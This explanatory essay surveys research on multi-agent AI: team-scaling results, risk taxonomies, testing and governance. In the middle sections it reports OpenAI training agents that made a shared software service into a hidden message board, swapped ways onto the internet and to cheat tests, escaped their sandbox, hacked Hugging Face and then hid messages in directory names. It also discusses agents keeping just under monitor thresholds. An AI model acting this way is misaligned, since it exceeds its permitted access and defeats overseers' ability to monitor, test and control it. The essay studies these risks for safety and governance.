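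The paper is unclear about whether these comparisons used equal budgets. It reports that all systems had the same number of reasoning tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). But it also reports that centralized teams had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, with almost the same overall success rate. Both can be true only if the budget left out some of the tokens the teams used. The gains in finance may therefore be partly due to the extra tokens.

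### What the formula predicts

The formula has 20 fitted numbers, which cover the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score on the task, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. It explains 37 per cent of the variation in scores for combinations left out of the fitting. In an earlier version with only four sets of tasks, it explained 51 per cent.

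A formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 of those 37 percentage points. Adding the single agent's score doesn't improve the forecasts. The measures of coordination probably add so little because Kim and colleagues gave each type of team one value per measure, whatever the task, so the measures do little more than identify which of the five designs a team has.

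The formula does better at choosing a design than at predicting a score. It picked the best of the five designs for 87 per cent of the left-out combinations, where guessing would get 20 per cent. Those combinations came from kinds of task that had been used to fit the formula. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole set of tasks, it predicted the success rates poorly. It predicted better for new models on a task used in the fitting, with an average error of about 8 percentage points on web browsing.

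### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, but their own averages include exceptions. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on a set of office tasks, even though single agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time. On command-line tasks, centralized teams did worse than single agents, which succeeded only 34 per cent of the time.

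They call this the most robust of their findings because the coefficient for the single agent's score survived two stricter statistical tests. But that coefficient is positive, which mainly means that teams do well on the tasks that single agents do well on. The claim about the threshold depends on a different coefficient, which measures how the single agent's score changes the effect of adding agents. That coefficient did not clearly survive either test. The idea may still be right, but the evidence for a threshold at 45 per cent is much weaker than they suggest.

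*PACE* (2026) adds that success rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink near that limit. An agent whose success rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent has more than doubled its odds of success. The same proportional increase in odds would raise a rate of 85 per cent only to 93. These shrinking gains could make a gradual change look like a threshold, but they can't explain why some teams do worse than a single agent.

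A theoretical paper, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), derives a similar levelling-off from a model of how teams combine their members' answers. It was written to explain Kim and colleagues' results, so it isn't an independent test.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the idea on new tasks, in which agents help a simulated customer. When the same model played the customer throughout, single agents were the better choice at every level of ability. Kim and colleagues' findings predict this for strong agents, but they also predict that a team would help weak ones. However, only two of the cases were clearly below the 45 per cent threshold, and changing the model that played the customer turned one tie into a 10-point advantage for the team. The customer also reveals information gradually, so the team can't divide up the work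 in advance as it could in financial analysis.

Kim and colleagues also warn that, on a fixed budget, once a team grows beyond three or four members, each has too little capacity to reason well. In *MonoScale* (2026), going from 10 to 20 agents raised accuracy on a very hard exam from 19.9 to 23.4 per cent. The ten new agents all used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the larger team had more ability to draw on as well as more members.

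## What does this mean for testing and governing many AI agents?

If a team of agents does its job badly, its developers can go back to using one agent. It is harder to recover if the group causes damage that tests of the individual agents did not reveal as a risk. According to Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own.

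Suppose a company runs 100 agents that share a database, which can handle 1,000 requests a minute. Each agent may send up to 20 requests a minute. No single agent can overload the database, so each one passes when tested alone. But if all 100 send 20 requests in the same minute, the database receives 2,000 and fails, even though every agent stayed within its limit.

The chance of an overload depends on whether the agents are busy at the same time. If each of the 100 agents is busy one minute in ten, independently of the others, about ten are busy at once, with a standard deviation of three. An overload needs more than 50 busy agents, which practically never happens. But if the agents are copies of one model that all react to an error message by retrying at full speed, one brief fault can make all 100 busy together. The company could prevent overloads by cutting each agent's limit to ten requests,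 but then an agent that was busy alone would work at half speed even though the database was nearly idle.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), the report behind the institute's claim, lists six ways a group of agents can fail: one unreliable agent derails a process that others depend on, agents miscommunicate, copies of the same model share blind spots, agents conform to each other, agents misjudge what others know or intend, or their aims conflict. An organisation can look for all six in advance, at least when it controls every agent, as in the settings the report covers.

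### Three failures and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals miss a possible outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

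In one experiment, two versions of GPT-3.5 often failed to coordinate when making way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American rule that drivers pull over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, although each acted correctly by its own rule. Models without this special training failed in 2 of 40.

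For conflict, they cite a test in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. Even the most advanced models avoided a collapse only 54 per cent of the time. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. That software was much simpler than a language model.

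Hammond and colleagues then give seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. They say the factors overlap and the list may be incomplete.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Main evidence they give |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Experiment: a trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or links change the whole group | Experiments with language models |
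| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour harmful traits | Experiment: cooperation declined over generations of GPT-4 agents but not of Claude agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off runaway changes | A real event, the 2010 flash crash, and the mathematics of simple learners |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make promises that nobody can revoke | Real cases involving automated weapons |
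| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Argument, and analogies with insects and simpler systems |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new ways to attack and new targets | Experiments with language models |

Of the three factors closest to complex-systems research, network effects have the most direct experimental support. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 by the eighth rewrite. If the same proportion was lost each time, each rewrite removed about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers. Someone who checked only one rewrite might have accepted so small a loss, but could also have predicted the eighth result by multiplication.

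Harmful instructions can also multiply as they spread. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, a doctored image spread through networks of up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

Two agents are enough to make a system unstable. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. As a hypothetical example, suppose one bot always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other charges 30 per cent more. Each round then multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, and a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. Either bot's pricing would look sensible against a rival with a fixed price. If the second bot added only 1 per cent,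 the price would slowly fall instead.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect instability. Q-learning, a common learning method, settles on the best behaviour under modest conditions when one agent uses it, but may cycle forever when several do. In some models, chaos becomes the normal result as the number of agents grows. But most of this work is on small abstract games and simple learners, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

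Emergent agency had the least evidence of the risk factors. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to say that a group, such as a termite colony building a mound, has a goal if this helps to predict what the group does. They acknowledge that it is the only risk factor they discuss without a case study, and that they knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. One of their security cases comes close, although a person supplied the goal. That person split the task of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them, and succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone.

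### Agents that found each other

Better evidence comes from May and June 2026, when OpenAI was training new research models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it meant agents to stay isolated from each other in most training and evaluation settings, but let them delegate work and exchange messages in a fraction of cases. Agents could install software through a shared service called Artifactory, and they began using it as a message board by leaving files there for one another.

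The agents used the board to share ways of reaching the internet and of cheating on cybersecurity tests, some of which had no honest solution. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 1,206 agents that communicated through the board and over 70,000 messages. Over 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

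Another group of OpenAI's agents had a timed web-research task and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write anyway and traded answers on a little-used German wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 of their posts. The investigators could see the posts but not the agents' private reasoning, so their account of the agents' motives is partly guesswork.

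Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. A single agent can carry out such a break-in, so these incidents are evidence about groups only if agents also passed information or work to each other.

Part of the OpenAI failure was individual too, because testing an agent alone can reveal that it is willing to cheat. The message board added a shared memory. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a way onto the internet by itself. A test of 100 isolated agents would miss the problem nine times out of ten. Among 1,206 isolated agents, about one would find the way out, and the discovery would end with that agent's task, whereas with a message board all the others can use it.

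The board also spoiled the tests. If agents share answers, their results are not independent, and a high score no longer shows what any one agent can do alone.

The way the agents treated each other makes this case the best candidate so far for emergent agency. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, "We should obey collective". The agent stalled, then apparently agreed to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task. The group's goal predicts this behavior better than the agent's own score does.

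Training may be a simpler explanation. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes interviews in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained that OpenAI's models now sometimes train alongside other agents, with tools for messaging and encouragement to reach objectives together. An agent with that training might defer to any message that seems to come from its peers. An experimenter could check by showing one agent a message board full of invented posts. If the agent sacrificed its own task for the nonexistent group, the behaviour would be an individual response that can be found by testing one agent in that context.

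### Testing whole groups

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no developer that applied security tests to more than one leading model at a time. They want developers to simulate groups of agents with varied partners, including malicious ones. The natural place for this is a *sandbox*, a closed environment whose contents can't affect the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that high-risk sectors may require agents to go through a completely sealed sandbox first.

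Testing groups of agents is expensive. If a group fails in one run out of 200, a tester needs about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and each run might involve a thousand agents. Ten models can form 715 different groups of four agents, with repeats allowed. Hammond and colleagues suggest training small, cheap models to stand in for large ones in a restricted setting. The stand-ins would have to respond to other agents as the large models do, but the naming games showed that models that give similar answers in isolation can respond very differently in groups.

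Agents can also escape from sandboxes. OpenAI was running its agents inside one, and they got out through the service that let them install software. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the general dilemma: a group of agents is economically useful because it can affect the world, but every channel through which it does so is a possible escape route. Testing a thousand agents is therefore itself hazardous, especially if the testers have removed some safeguards to see what the models can do.

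Measuring agents under deployment conditions takes fewer resources, but the testers have to know those conditions. A company that controls all of its agents can record the messages they receive and use them as test cases. Reid and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from federated settings, where several organisations share control, and from open environments. When agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. Competing developers could test their agents together, but Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder this and think governments may have to arrange it. The study by Reid and colleagues was the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

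### Watching the whole and slowing it down

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that general intelligence might first appear as *patchwork AGI*, a network of agents that each have only some of the necessary skills. A test of any single agent would miss it, so they want agents to trade in controlled markets with four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole, and outside regulation. They expect no single measure to be enough. One layer can catch what another misses only if they tend to fail at different times, which is doubtful if the same few models run both the agents and the monitors.

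They also think a group may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. This is plausible for a market in which every agent must register and keep records. But OpenAI's agents hid their messages in a place that nobody had designed for messages.

Monitoring would track totals and patterns, such as how often agents interact, who controls the computing power and whether a tightly connected core is forming. OpenAI had such a signal before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's agents overloaded Artifactory in early July and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, cleared the message board and fixed the flaw by 6 July. The agents were soon communicating again by encoding messages in directory names, according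 to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026). The outage had alerted OpenAI to a problem, but the company repaired the software without understanding what the agents were doing.

Agents can also learn to avoid setting off an alarm. If a monitor reacts to 1,000 transactions a minute, a capable group may keep to 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend hidden thresholds that change over time, but then honest operators won't know the limit either.

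Someone then has to read the records. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages take 583 hours to read, or almost 15 working weeks, not counting the agents' reasoning. The three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacks. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. They examined only the events of 7 to 13 July because that was the period OpenAI had asked about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

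Other measures slow agents down or keep them apart. Tomašev and colleagues propose *circuit breakers*, automatic rules that first limit the rate of interactions or raise their cost, and in an emergency pause everything inessential. They also suggest a small charge for each interaction, and barriers that force requests between parts of the market through a monitored gateway. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting how many agents can interact, and how many update at the same time.

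All of this slows the agents down, and speed is often the reason for using them. A pause can also do harm if it stops some agents and not others, as happened in the flash crash when trading firms paused separately. Stopping an agent isn't enough if it has already delegated the work, so the system needs a record of every subtask. Human approval of important actions is limited by how fast people can check them. A person who checks one action a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, and a large group of agents can produce that many in seconds.

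Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful operators may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents, but admit that the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate beforehand. Enforcement needs some central authority over the market, and people or agents who captured that authority could turn the safeguards off.

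### Mixing models

Hammond and colleagues recommend using different models so that one fault doesn't affect every agent. Suppose three agents check a document and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If they are copies with the same blind spots, one error in ten still gets through, and the second and third checks add nothing. Gradient Institute's *Your First Gradient Brief* (2026) warns that people can easily mistake agreement between agents for reliability.

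Models from different companies may still share faults because their training data overlap. Only a few companies can afford to build leading models, so there is little variety to choose from.

Diversity can also cause the failure it is supposed to prevent. The two driving models were a more diverse pair than the models without special training, and they blocked the emergency vehicle far more often. Differences between agents are useful for checking a document because they lead to different mistakes, but agents need to be alike when deciding which side of the road to use. A designer therefore has to decide which behaviours should vary, rather than favour diversity in general.

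### Acting before the evidence is in

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for intervening in a complex system may weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing borders, for example, helps most at the start of a pandemic, when little is known, and may achieve little once the disease is widespread. If faults spread between AI systems in a similar way, regulators need the power to act early and on a scale that matches the spread. Kolt and colleagues accept that this may require automated oversight, despite its flaws.

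Acting earlier means more false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches every dangerous cascade but also gives a false alarm on one day in 100. If a dangerous cascade begins on one day in 1,000, there will be about ten false alarms for each real one. Pausing the system at every alarm is worthwhile only if a cascade does more harm than about 11 pauses. That may well be true for a power grid, but it is less likely for a group of agents that drafts marketing emails.

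Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change as regulators learn. Several existing frameworks allow for this, including the EU's AI Act, but they don't specify what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues don't necessarily see that omission as a defect, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But it leaves companies unsure when the rules will change, and it lets a regulator ignore inconvenient evidence.

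Liability is another gap. Hammond and colleagues point out that a person is often liable only for failing to take reasonable care. If the 100 agents that overloaded the database had belonged to 100 different owners, each owner could say that their agent had kept to its limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents like a firm, which the law can hold responsible as a unit. But agents that met by chance on a message board lack a firm's registered name and assets.

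### How much does complexity explain?

Warnings that rely on the word "complex" can be vague, because the word explains little by itself. Kolt and colleagues begin their list of complex properties in AI with "nonlinear growth", and their examples include training computation that grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. That trend is steady and easier to forecast than most things about AI, and it has little to do with interacting parts. A warning about the shared database is more useful, because readers can tell from it what to measure and at what level the trouble starts.

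Many systems called swarms are small and centrally directed. *Agent swarms*, from the UK's environment department (Defra), describes a trial in which one orchestrator coordinated specialist agents and a person approved the work. If an orchestrator has four specialists that communicate only with it, there are four links to check. Among 1,206 agents that can all read one message board, there are 726,615 possible pairs. Warnings based on large groups that share a message board don't automatically apply to small, centrally directed ones.

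Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argues that an ordinary agent swarm is better described as a "prompt management strategy", since many focused prompts can work better than one cluttered one. That is a fair description of popular coding tools, but Newport added a correction on 1 September because the essay had given the impression that only a few independent loops were behind the Hugging Face attack. Central direction may also become less common, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that fixed roles will give way to models that learn in training to create and coordinate other agents as needed.

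Some groups of agents have been predictable, including the simulated networks whose members shared posts, but in those experiments the researchers decided what an agent could see and gave it two possible answers. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, turned a software service into a message board and, after losing it, made another out of directory names. A table of responses to known messages would not have included either channel, so a forecaster would also have needed to ask what the agents could write to and who else could read it.
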